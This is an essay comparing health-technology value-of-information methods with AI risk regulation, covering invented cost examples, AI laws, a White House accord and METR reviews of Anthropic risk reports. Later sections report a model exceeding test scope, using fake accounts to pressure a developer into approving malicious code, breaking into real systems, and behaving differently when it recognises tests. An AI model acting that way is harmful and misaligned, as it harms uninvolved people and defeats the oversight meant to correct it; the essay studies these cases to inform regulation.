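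The NHS strategy group first saw the antibiotics model at a seminar on the same day it met to discuss the topic. Nobody could rerun the model that afternoon to test a member's objection. Panel members wanted more detail about the inputs and assumptions, and Claxton and colleagues suggested sending it in advance and letting panels ask for changes. Timing matters even more if an agency does the analysis only after approval, because the best study may no longer be possible by then.

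The smaller trial of the invented drug would cost a research funder £10 million and produce a net gain of £34.5 million, in the form of better health and savings in the NHS. A funder that judges itself by publications or scientific discoveries would get little credit for that gain, and NICE, which does value it, cannot pay for the trial. The trial might therefore not happen even if each organisation acted sensibly by its own standards.

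Some of the distrust of these numbers is reasonable. In the NICE pilot, changing an assumption about how patients respond to screening for macular degeneration barely affected the estimate of cost-effectiveness, but raised the EVPI for one group of patients from £6.3 million to £30.5 million. A £3 million study would cost less than the EVPI at either figure and so pass the first test, but a £10 million study would fail at the lower one. Andronis adds that such predictions are hard to check, because a study's benefits take many years to appear and by then are hard to separate from the effects of other changes.

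Andronis also points out that a funder may have aims that the calculation leaves out, such as fairness to people with rare diseases or training new researchers. A committee can weigh those aims separately, but members may reasonably suspect that a figure in millions of pounds will dominate the discussion. Expressing the result in a unit that people already use can reduce that risk. Trial Forge, an initiative to make clinical trials more efficient, did this when it added a value-of-information criterion to its guidance. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* applies the criterion to 53 ways of recruiting patients and 51 ways of keeping them in a trial, and gives the value of more research as the number of extra participants per 1,000.

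### Whether the method failed or nobody had to use it

A sceptic could argue that funders have had more than 20 years to adopt the method and have mostly chosen not to. Supporters used to blame slow computers, but regression methods and free software have mostly solved that problem, and use is still low. The Society for Medical Decision Making (SMDM) wrote in a June 2026 course description that the method "has rarely been used in practice" for setting research priorities or designing studies. The Society was advertising training by experts in the method, who have no reason to play down its success.

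Supporters can reply that the pilots mostly gave the results to people who could do little with them. NICE's research committee could not fund studies. SWOG's committee did not control drug prices or make the final funding decision, and no fixed budget forced it to drop the lowest-ranked trials in its pilot. The NIHR proposals had already been decided. On this view, EVPI results went unused more because of the committees' limited powers than because of the quality of the analysis.

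That explanation fits most of the record, but not the NHS research programme, whose panels were responsible for choosing research. They saw the results during a real funding round and were still lukewarm. Their reaction is weak evidence against the method, because it comes from 21 people and a first attempt that covered a handful of topics. But it suggests that giving a committee authority to act would not be enough if members did not trust the inputs or could not see how the analysis should affect their choice.

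Low use does not show whether the method is accurate, since an organisation can ignore good advice or follow bad advice for years. A funder could learn more from a simple experiment. It would randomly choose which proposals came with a value-of-information estimate, have the committee score all proposals twice, and state beforehand how a low or negative estimate should affect funding. This would show whether the estimates change decisions, which the SWOG pilot could not. Finding out whether the changed decisions were better would take much longer.

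## Setting up an AI risk decision in the same way

AI regulators also have to choose between acting on present evidence and waiting for more. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, describes this as an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The review makes no policy recommendations, though other people have argued for acting early or for waiting.

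### Firmer evidence or earlier action

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced AI models, and wrote that regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science. Several members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that such models would cause mass casualties. The same year, 17 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted regulators to first find out how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

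Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote all of these and argue that too high a standard can stop the evidence from appearing. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure. A good safety record can be misleading when the danger is a rare disaster, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986. Tobacco companies used calls for more proof to delay regulation for years. Casper and colleagues also note that five of the 17 researchers had industry ties that their article did not list, which is a reason to check the researchers' argument carefully but does not make it wrong.

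The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Casper and colleagues separate substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, such as registering a model or reporting incidents. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. The 17 researchers also called for incident reporting and monitoring, but didn't give regulators a particular role. In Claxton's terms, a substantive rule is a choice between treatments and a process rule is a way of gathering information. The main remaining disagreement is over what should happen to the model while that information is gathered.

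Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, takes a middle position he calls "radical optionality", which means keeping governments able to regulate later. He thinks it is better than the status quo under most views of the risk, but accepts that people confident in restrictive rules may disagree.

### A hypothetical model

In this invented example, a new AI model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If it is, a year of unrestricted use would cost society £30 billion. Restrictions would prevent that loss but would cost £1 billion in lost benefits whether or not the model is dangerous.

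| | Cost if dangerous | Cost if safe | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | £30bn | £0 | £1.5bn |
| Restrict | £1bn | £1bn | £1bn |
| Learn the truth, then choose | £1bn | £0 | £0.05bn |

The regulator should restrict the model, even though it is probably safe. Perfect information would reduce the expected cost from £1 billion to £0.05 billion, so the EVPI is £0.95 billion. Allowing the model would be better only if the chance of danger were below one in 30.

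Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. The chance of an alarm is 13.5%. After an alarm, the chance of danger is about 30% and the regulator should restrict the model. After a pass, the chance of danger is only 1.2% and the regulator should allow it. The expected cost is £0.135 billion for restrictions after an alarm, plus £0.3 billion for dangerous models that the test misses. The total is £0.435 billion, compared with £1 billion for restricting without a test, so the test is worth £0.565 billion if the result is instant.

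If the test caught only 30% of dangerous models, it would be worth nothing, because the chance of danger after a pass would still be 3.9% and the regulator would restrict the model whatever the result. With the same rate of false alarms, a test has to catch at least 41% of dangerous models to be able to change the decision. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends specifying which decisions depend on an evaluation before building it, and this example is a good reason to do so.

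A weak test can also do harm if people trust it too much. If the regulator thought the test caught 80% when it really caught 30%, it would allow the model after a pass. The expected cost would be £1.16 billion, £0.16 billion more than with no test.

The starting probability matters just as much:

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Choice now | EVPI | Value of the 80% test, if instant |
|---|---|---|---|
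| 0.5% | Allow | £0.145bn | £0.017bn |
| 3.3% | Tied | £0.967bn | £0.677bn |
| 5% | Restrict | £0.95bn | £0.565bn |
| 20% | Restrict | £0.8bn | £0 |

The test can change the decision only if the chance of danger is between about 0.4% and 13.4%. Below that range, the regulator should allow the model even if the test raises an alarm, and above it, the regulator should restrict the model even if the model passes.

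Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, reaches a similar three-part answer by comparing the expected losses from wrongly blocking a technology and wrongly allowing it. If one loss is much larger than the other, the regulator should give a red or green light immediately. When the two are closer, the best policy is an amber light, which Kaivanto calls "wait-and-monitor".

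### What to do while the test runs

If the test takes six months and costs build up evenly over the year, the regulator also has to choose a policy for the first six months. At a 5% chance of danger, restricting the model until the result arrives has an expected cost of £0.72 billion, while allowing it until then has an expected cost of £0.97 billion. Even with the cheaper interim policy, the delay halves the value of the test, from £0.565 billion to about £0.28 billion.

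At a 0.5% chance of danger, it is better to allow the model during the test, at an expected cost of £0.14 billion compared with £0.57 billion for restricting it. A rule that regulators should always wait for evidence, or never wait, would be wrong in one of these cases.

These figures assume that the regulator can change its mind at no cost. Each side in the dispute worries that this is false for a different choice:

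| At a 5% chance of danger | Restrict during the test | Allow during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator can reverse either choice | £0.72bn | £0.97bn |
| Restrictions stay all year, even after a pass | £1bn | £0.97bn |
| Nobody can withdraw the model after release | £0.72bn | £1.5bn |

If restrictions are hard to lift, allowing the model during the test becomes slightly better, which supports people who fear entrenched rules. If release is permanent, the case for restricting first becomes much stronger. Release could be permanent if the developer published the model's weights, the numbers that define it, because anyone could then keep a copy. In the health framework, these are irrecoverable costs, and they can arise from either allowing or restricting the model. Much of the disagreement over how much evidence to demand could therefore be about which mistake would be easier to undo.

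Using an AI model may also reveal dangers that a test would miss. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing, which risks spreading a dangerous technology, from learning by waiting, which delays any benefits. They prove that a cap on how fast a technology can grow, adjusted as evidence arrives, gives the best worst-case result when a developer may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. In their mathematical model, nobody can scale a technology back down after it has spread.

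A limited release of the invented model during the test, at a tenth of normal use, would increase the expected cost by £25 million if costs rose in proportion to use. That would be worthwhile if experience from the release raised the share of dangerous models caught from 80% to at least 83.5%.

The cheapest evidence may be what developers already have. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know about training data, safety problems and internal test results that outsiders often cannot see. If the developer of the invented model had already run the test, requiring it to disclose the result would be worth the full £0.565 billion, twice as much as a new six-month test. This is a strong argument for the process rules that Casper and colleagues favour, as long as developers cannot hide bad results.

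### When evidence is sufficient

American and Canadian drug regulators require "substantial evidence" that a drug works, which usually means two well-controlled trials. Krebs, Bubela and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the substance in substantial evidence*, propose a definition based on value of information. Evidence is substantial when the expected net health value of further research is zero or less. This net value accounts for the health patients lose while they wait for a better drug, but not for the financial cost of the study.

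The regulator's options would correspond to the four that Claxton and colleagues proposed for NICE. Krebs and colleagues illustrate the definition with invented treatments for 500 patients a year. In their example, a trial takes two years to report, and its results are useful for ten years.

| Chance of cure (new, old) | Regulator's attitude to risk | Gain from research | Loss from delay | Net value of research | Is the evidence substantial? |
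|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65%, 55% | Neutral | 435.5 years | 127.4 years | 308.1 years | No |
| 39%, 34% | Neutral | 526.8 years | 63.7 years | 463.1 years | No |
| 39%, 34% | Risk-seeking | 80.0 years | 254.5 years | −174.5 years | Yes |

The years in the table are years of good health. The last two rows use the same evidence about the same treatments, but the risk-seeking regulator gives extra credit to the treatment with the more uncertain effect, in the hope of a large gain. Krebs and colleagues think this attitude can be reasonable when existing treatments have failed patients. But the standard has a weakness, because a regulator could make almost any evidence sufficient by choosing its attitude to risk after seeing the evidence.

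An AI regulator that used the same standard would have to state its attitude to risk in advance. Risk neutrality is also harder to justify for AI than for medicines, because a catastrophe could rule out any later decisions that might offset the loss.

For the invented AI model, the evidence is insufficient if the six-month test costs less than £0.28 billion. The regulator should still restrict the model while the test runs. If the only available test caught 30% of dangerous models, the evidence would already be sufficient to decide, and the regulator should restrict the model even though it has a 95% chance of being safe.

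This conflicts with a rule that requires strong evidence for restricting a model and none for allowing it. That rule is lopsided in the same way as the significance test. Its defenders can reply that restrictions are hard to repeal. The reversibility table shows that this is a good reply if the restrictions would stay in place after a pass, which depends on the particular restriction.

### Published calculations about AI risk

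Some published work on AI risk uses the phrase "value of information" but measures something else. For *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). They used the interviews to write 75 questions about future events. Eight superforecasters then estimated how each answer would change their belief that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

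The study measures the expected size of that change in belief. The highest-scoring question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, and it scored 6.3% of the possible maximum. Questions that would have answers by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

These scores can help people decide what to watch for, but they don't include a decision or a loss. News that reduced the invented model's chance of being dangerous from 40% to 20% would change beliefs a lot, but it would have no value to the regulator, who should restrict the model either way. News that reduced the chance from 4% to 3% would have value because it would change the decision.

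*Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) links information to decisions by adapting EVPI to global catastrophes. Its worked example covers asteroids and nuclear war, and it mentions AI only as another possible risk. To avoid putting a price on lives, Barrett compares options by how much risk they remove per dollar. This can help a funder divide a budget, but an AI regulator would still have to decide how much benefit to give up for a given reduction in risk.

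Companies can use the method for smaller decisions. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) proposes using EVSI to choose which AI trials an organisation should fund. It advises against a pilot that costs more than its information is worth, unless there is another reason to run it. A "shadow run" shows the system's errors but not its benefits, so its EVSI is zero for estimating how much value the system would add.

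*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) comes closer to the regulator's problem. It models a regulator that wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe without delaying AI development by more than a year. Whether the regulator can do both depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If the regulator has to allow for the lowest productivity at which the paper's main policy works, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If it knew that productivity was at the scenario's central value, customers would lose 4.1% under the cheapest version of the policy. Learning this could therefore save customers about 9% of the value of those services, though Gan does not calculate an EVPI.

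### Which inputs have real estimates

None of the numbers for the invented model has a reliable real equivalent:

| Input | What is available | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger | Expert judgements, such as 17% for extinction by 2100 | They are not about a particular model |
| Size of the loss | $10 billion to infinity for a global catastrophe | The range is too wide to settle a decision |
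| Cost of restriction | 13% of five years of AI services in Gan's scenario | It depends on the rule and on assumed inputs |
| Test accuracy | Scores on safety tests | They do not show what share of dangerous models a test catches |
| Lifetime of a result | Rapid changes in capability | Nobody knows how well a result applies to the next model |

**Probability.** The 17% is an average from the experts in McCaslin and colleagues' study, who were already highly concerned about AI. Gan's scenario uses a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI if development goes ahead at full speed. That figure is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Formal elicitation could make such estimates more transparent, but it cannot replace missing data. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probability estimates for this kind of risk are not meaningful,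 because there is no past data to check them against.

That is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but a regulator that allows the invented model still acts as if the chance of danger were below one in 30. The regulator could use a range instead, as *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* suggests. For any chance between 0.5% and 5%, EVPI is between £0.145 billion and £0.967 billion, so a £50 million study that quickly gave a near-perfect answer would be worth its cost throughout the range. The regulator would still have to decide what to do in the meantime.

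**Loss.** The range from $10 billion to infinity comes from estimates Barrett collected. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) presents an economic model in which a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid even an almost negligible risk of extinction.

Once restriction is the best choice, a larger loss does not make information more valuable. The invented model's EVPI stays at £0.95 billion, because knowing the truth can only help by avoiding the restriction of a safe model. But as the loss grows, the test must catch a larger share of dangerous models before a pass can justify allowing the model. With 10% false alarms, it must catch at least 41% of them if the loss is £30 billion, 94% if it is £300 billion and 99.4% if it is £3 trillion. If the loss is infinite, no benefit can make up for any remaining risk, so no test that ever misses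 a dangerous model is good enough and the calculation is no longer useful.

If the restrictions cost £2 billion instead of £1 billion, restricting the invented model would cost more than allowing it. Even at £1 billion, they would need to prevent at least two-thirds of the expected loss to be worthwhile, and Bengio and colleagues find that evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice is limited. Kaivanto doubts that anyone can credibly estimate the costs of wrongly blocking or allowing a general-purpose model, because it has so many possible uses. Estimates for a narrower decision, such as whether to allow a model to give medical advice, would be easier to defend.

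**Test accuracy.** Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Developers also cannot give reliable numerical assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a test. These are differences in scores, not in the share of dangerous models caught. If that share fell by a similar amount, from 80% to 60%, the value of the invented test would halve to £0.275 billion.

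Researchers could estimate the missing rates by training some models to have a hidden dangerous behaviour, mixing them with ordinary models, and counting the hits and false alarms. The result might be too optimistic, since a planted behaviour could be easier to find than one that developed by itself.

**Lifetime.** Bengio and colleagues write that leading systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major laws usually take years. If a new model replaces the hypothetical one after nine months, the result of the six-month test is useful for only three months, and the test's value falls from £0.28 billion to £0.14 billion. A one-month test that caught only 60% of dangerous models would be worth £0.18 billion over the same nine months. The six-month test is better only if the model stays in use for at least 11 months, or if the test result also applies to the next model.

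## What an AI regulator could take from the health record

NICE can attach conditions to a drug because the NHS does not routinely pay for it until NICE approves. The manufacturer loses sales while it waits, so it has a reason to produce evidence and accept a contract. AI developers, by contrast, can usually release a model without permission, and people are already using it while the regulator waits for evidence. An AI regulator that copied NICE's calculations would still lack NICE's leverage, so regulators can learn more from the institutions than from the formulas.

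### What gives NICE its bargaining power

| What NICE relies on | Does an AI regulator have it? |
|---|---|
| Control of payment | No. Customers pay developers directly, and some models are free. |
| A stated threshold | Only for deciding which models or harms the rules cover |
| A defined population | Rarely, because one model has many uses |
| A company that wants access | Yes in a large market, less so in a small one |

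A government can refuse to buy a model for its own offices, but this does not affect anyone else's use. The closest substitute for controlling payment is controlling whether a model can be sold, which makes an AI regulator more like a medicines regulator than like NICE.

The thresholds in AI law serve a different purpose from NICE's. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one incident. Neither law's threshold sets the probability of catastrophe above which someone has to restrict the model.

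Developers set those limits themselves and can move them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes since the previous report to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. NICE's threshold also changed in 2026, but ministers made that change, and they do not sell the drugs NICE assesses.

Net benefit is hard to calculate for an AI model because the model has no defined population. The invented drug had 5,000 eligible patients a year, all with the same disease. One AI model may draft letters for some people and look for flaws in software for others, so an average over all its users would not mean much. A regulator could define a population by choosing a single use, but this would not cover harm the model causes outside that use.

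### Current AI rules beside the health categories

The EU has the strongest powers. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 offers one way to comply. Developers who sign it agree to send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each of these models, but they choose their own criteria for acceptable risk. The Act as adopted lets the European Commission enforce these duties from August 2026. The Commission can test a model, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need approval before releasing a model.

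California relies more on publicity. Under SB 53, enacted in 2025, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU could fine the same company up to $300 million. A developer can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

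Governments also test models by agreement with developers. The UK government set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) to do this but did not give it the power to block releases. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary testing agreements with the US government in 2024.

The newest arrangement is the White House accord signed in September 2026 by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Its four commitments had no dates until a meeting on 3 December. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to "monitor model safety" by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire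 auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Each of these arrangements resembles one of the health categories, but with something important missing:

| AI arrangement | Nearest health category | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Release to selected users only | Only in research (OIR) | A defined study, and protection for outsiders |
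| General release with monitoring and incident reports | Approval with research (AWR) | A deadline and a second appraisal |
| Government testing before release | A trial before NICE's appraisal | A decision that depends on the result |
| The White House accord | Managed access | A penalty for failing to deliver |

Restricting an AI model's release contains the model less well than an "only in research" (OIR) decision contains a drug, because the developer's own staff may be using the model and it may be able to act over the internet. Anthropic counts internal use among the possible routes to catastrophic harm, including irreversible harm.

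Even a safety test can affect outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked the company's Mythos 5 model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

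The comparison between AWR and the reporting duties in Europe and California fails for a different reason. These duties are closer to the side-effect reports that doctors make about any licensed drug. They can reveal a problem, but they do not set a date when someone must review all the evidence and decide again.

### What METR could and could not conclude

A series of outside reviews of Anthropic shows how much a reviewer can achieve without NICE's powers. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In its August report, Anthropic argued that the models it had by mid-July 2026 posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend, which is known as misalignment.

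The company argues that the models probably do not have strong hidden abilities, that known misalignment would do little harm on average, and that severe misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely. It adds that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm. The company states its main claims in phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", which one reader might take to mean 10% and another 40%. In the invented AI example, the regulator should allow the model only if the chance of danger is below one in 30, so it could not decide based on a phrase this vague.

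Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this argument for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

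| Question | The reviewers' answer |
|---|---|
| Was the risk of catastrophe low in July? | Probably |
| What kept it low? | Mainly the models' limited abilities, more than safeguards or alignment training |
| Did the report confidently rule out misalignment? | No, it was "far from adequate" for this |
| Would the methods have detected a higher risk? | They were not confident of this |
| Was Anthropic's monitoring as good as the public evidence suggested? | Probably not, judging by examples missing from the public version |

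The second answer limits how long the first remains useful. If the models were safe mainly because they could not do enough damage, the conclusion no longer applies once a more capable model arrives, however recent the report is. A regulator should therefore tie the next review to an increase in ability as well as to a date.

The fourth answer is a warning that the evidence cannot offer much reassurance, because the methods behind it might miss a higher risk. The invented test that caught only 30% of dangerous models had the same weakness.

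METR (2026) had found a similar gap in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier case that its models posed very little risk through automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had based part of its case on a staff survey with too few respondents, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was reassured mainly by evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests. AWR should produce this kind of evidence, but no contract had required it here, and the reassurance came only after people had started using the model.

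With access to much more non-public data, METR reached a less reassuring conclusion in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

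Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. NICE also withholds information, but mainly about prices. A doctor who disagrees with NICE about a cancer drug can usually read the trial results, but an outside scientist has little evidence with which to check METR's conclusions about Anthropic.

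After all three reviews, METR's reviewers agreed that the risk was low but had doubts about the evidence or the threshold. A NICE committee with similar doubts about a promising medicine would have to choose between approval, refusal and managed access, but METR's reviews did not require anyone to make such a choice.

### When approval cannot be reversed

The most obvious lesson from health is to approve early, collect data and withdraw approval if the results are bad. This can work for a model that people reach through the developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off. It does not work once the developer has published the model's weights, because a regulator that sees bad results two years later can change the rules for the next model but cannot recall this one.

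If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the regulator needs its most important evidence before publication. The developer can offer hosted access first and publish the weights later, which keeps both choices open while evidence accumulates. Supporters of open models can fairly object that this delays independent research on the weights. The regulator could give selected researchers early access, although each extra copy makes a leak more likely.

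Withdrawing the model also comes too late for people it has already harmed, who may have had no part in the decision to use it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts that in one run of the AISI test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. The developer had not agreed to take part and had nothing to gain, whereas patients in a drug trial consent to the risk and may benefit from the treatment.

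Health decisions also affect people other than the patients being treated, but NICE has a duty to count the patients whose care a new drug displaces. A contract between an AI developer and its customer covers only those two parties, so a refund to the customer would not compensate other people the model harmed. A regulator could make the developer liable to those people or require it to buy insurance. But no company could cover catastrophic losses, so compensation cannot replace prevention for the worst risks.

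### Evidence from developers and their models

Drug manufacturers also pay for and run most of the trials that NICE relies on, so AI developers aren't unusual in producing the evidence about their own systems. Health systems have responded with trial registration, inspections and, in the Dutch scheme, an independent institute that analyses the data. AI regulators could copy these measures without agreeing on a single probability.

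One of Anthropic's own searches shows why outside review matters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 records of safety tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. The search had missed a set of records, which staff noticed while preparing files for METR, and they found a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. To its credit, the company disclosed all this itself, but it found the gap only because an outside organization was going to see the files.

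A harder problem is that the model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. A drug has the same chemical effect inside and outside a trial, although the patients may differ, as NHS cancer records have shown. The remedy in health is to monitor routine use, and AI regulators can do the same within the limits of privacy. This would help them learn about ordinary failures, but they could not safely wait for a catastrophic one.

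Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested and newer models better behaved, according to XenoSpectrum, but they disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they recognised the test. Both explanations fit the results but support opposite decisions about release, much as several survival curves can fit the same trial and predict very different lifetimes. More runs of the same test would not show which explanation is right, so a regulator would need a different study, such as one that makes the test harder to recognise and measures how much the behaviour changes.

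The number of runs matters as well. The 43 runs were enough to reveal behaviour that occurred in about a fifth of them. But if a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, a test of 43 runs has a 96% chance of missing it, and a popular model may complete millions of tasks a day.

Critics also doubt that METR can be an effective check. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to the company socially, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison is weak on the most important point, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises METR staff access similar to an employee's and says that evaluators should not hold equity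 in the company. These terms give METR more information and remove one conflict of interest, but they don't give it any power to act on its findings.

### Rivals who do not wait

If England refuses a drug, patients in France may still receive it, with no effect on anyone in England. AI is different because a country that restricts one model may still suffer the same harm from a foreign rival. Suppose a rival will release an equally dangerous version of the invented AI model after three months. Restricting the model for a year would still cost £1 billion, but would prevent an expected loss of only about £0.38 billion. A three-month restriction would prevent the same loss for £0.25 billion, so a short delay could be worthwhile even when a long one is not.

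Developers make a version of this argument for themselves. Amodei says, in a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that a company can raise the whole industry's standards much more effectively if it is at the frontier. This is partly true, but every leading company could use it to justify carrying on. Mowshowitz also reports a complaint by a critic, Nathan Calvin, that Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. In health, the equivalent would be a manufacturer writing the rule for withdrawing its own product and then removing that rule. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

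Competition is a stronger objection to long restrictions than to evidence duties. A developer can usually keep selling its model while an auditor reads its records, so the duty need not give a foreign rival much of a lead. Publishing the auditor's findings can do the developer more harm than the audit itself if they reveal how it trains its models. The harm depends on the question the auditor is answering. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would operate outside the companies' control. Apart from the exceptions it noted, METR did not have to leave out anything important to its conclusions. A regulator could start with questions like this one, which reviewers can answer largely in public.

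### Whether the precedent misleads

The health comparison may make weak AI oversight look better than it is. For example, if an AI regulator called a voluntary audit "conditional approval", people might wrongly assume that somebody could refuse approval. Health systems had trials, contracts and a common unit of benefit, yet their conditional schemes often ran late and seldom ended in withdrawal. An AI regulator would begin with less evidence and fewer powers.

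A second objection is that AI safety is not ready for this kind of process. Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, argues that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she describes companies' claims as too imprecise to prove or disprove, and says there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, testing a wide range of hypotheses and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, outside scientists could help set standards, and everyone could judge how good the evaluators were.

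The best reply is that the procedural parts of a health contract need no agreed probability or value of life. The multiple sclerosis scheme, for example, could have set a rule for inconclusive results without a better model. The accord could use the same four parts:

| Part | The accord's dates from December 2026 | What a health-style contract could add |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Auditors will "monitor model safety" | For Anthropic, would its monitoring have caught the nine runs in the AISI test? |
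| Deadline | Companies hire an auditor by 31 December | A date for the auditor's report |
| Data owner | Not covered | The auditor gets the records directly and lists anything withheld |
| Exit rule | A board committee aims to review compliance | No wider release if the report is late or the monitoring fails |

This reply only partly answers Cotra, because a question fixed in advance can miss a danger nobody has thought of. Anthropic's fourth break-in, for example, was in records that its first search did not cover. An auditor therefore needs both a specific question that it must answer by the deadline and enough access to look for other problems. Health schemes mostly needed only the specific question, because doctors already knew they wanted to measure survival or disability.

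The exit rule also needs someone who can enforce it. The European Commission could demand records and require a developer to withdraw a model, but it would have to defend that decision against a company with far more information. California could fine a developer that broke its own published framework, but the developer could rewrite the framework first. Under the accord, a company could still release its next model after an auditor found that its monitoring had failed.
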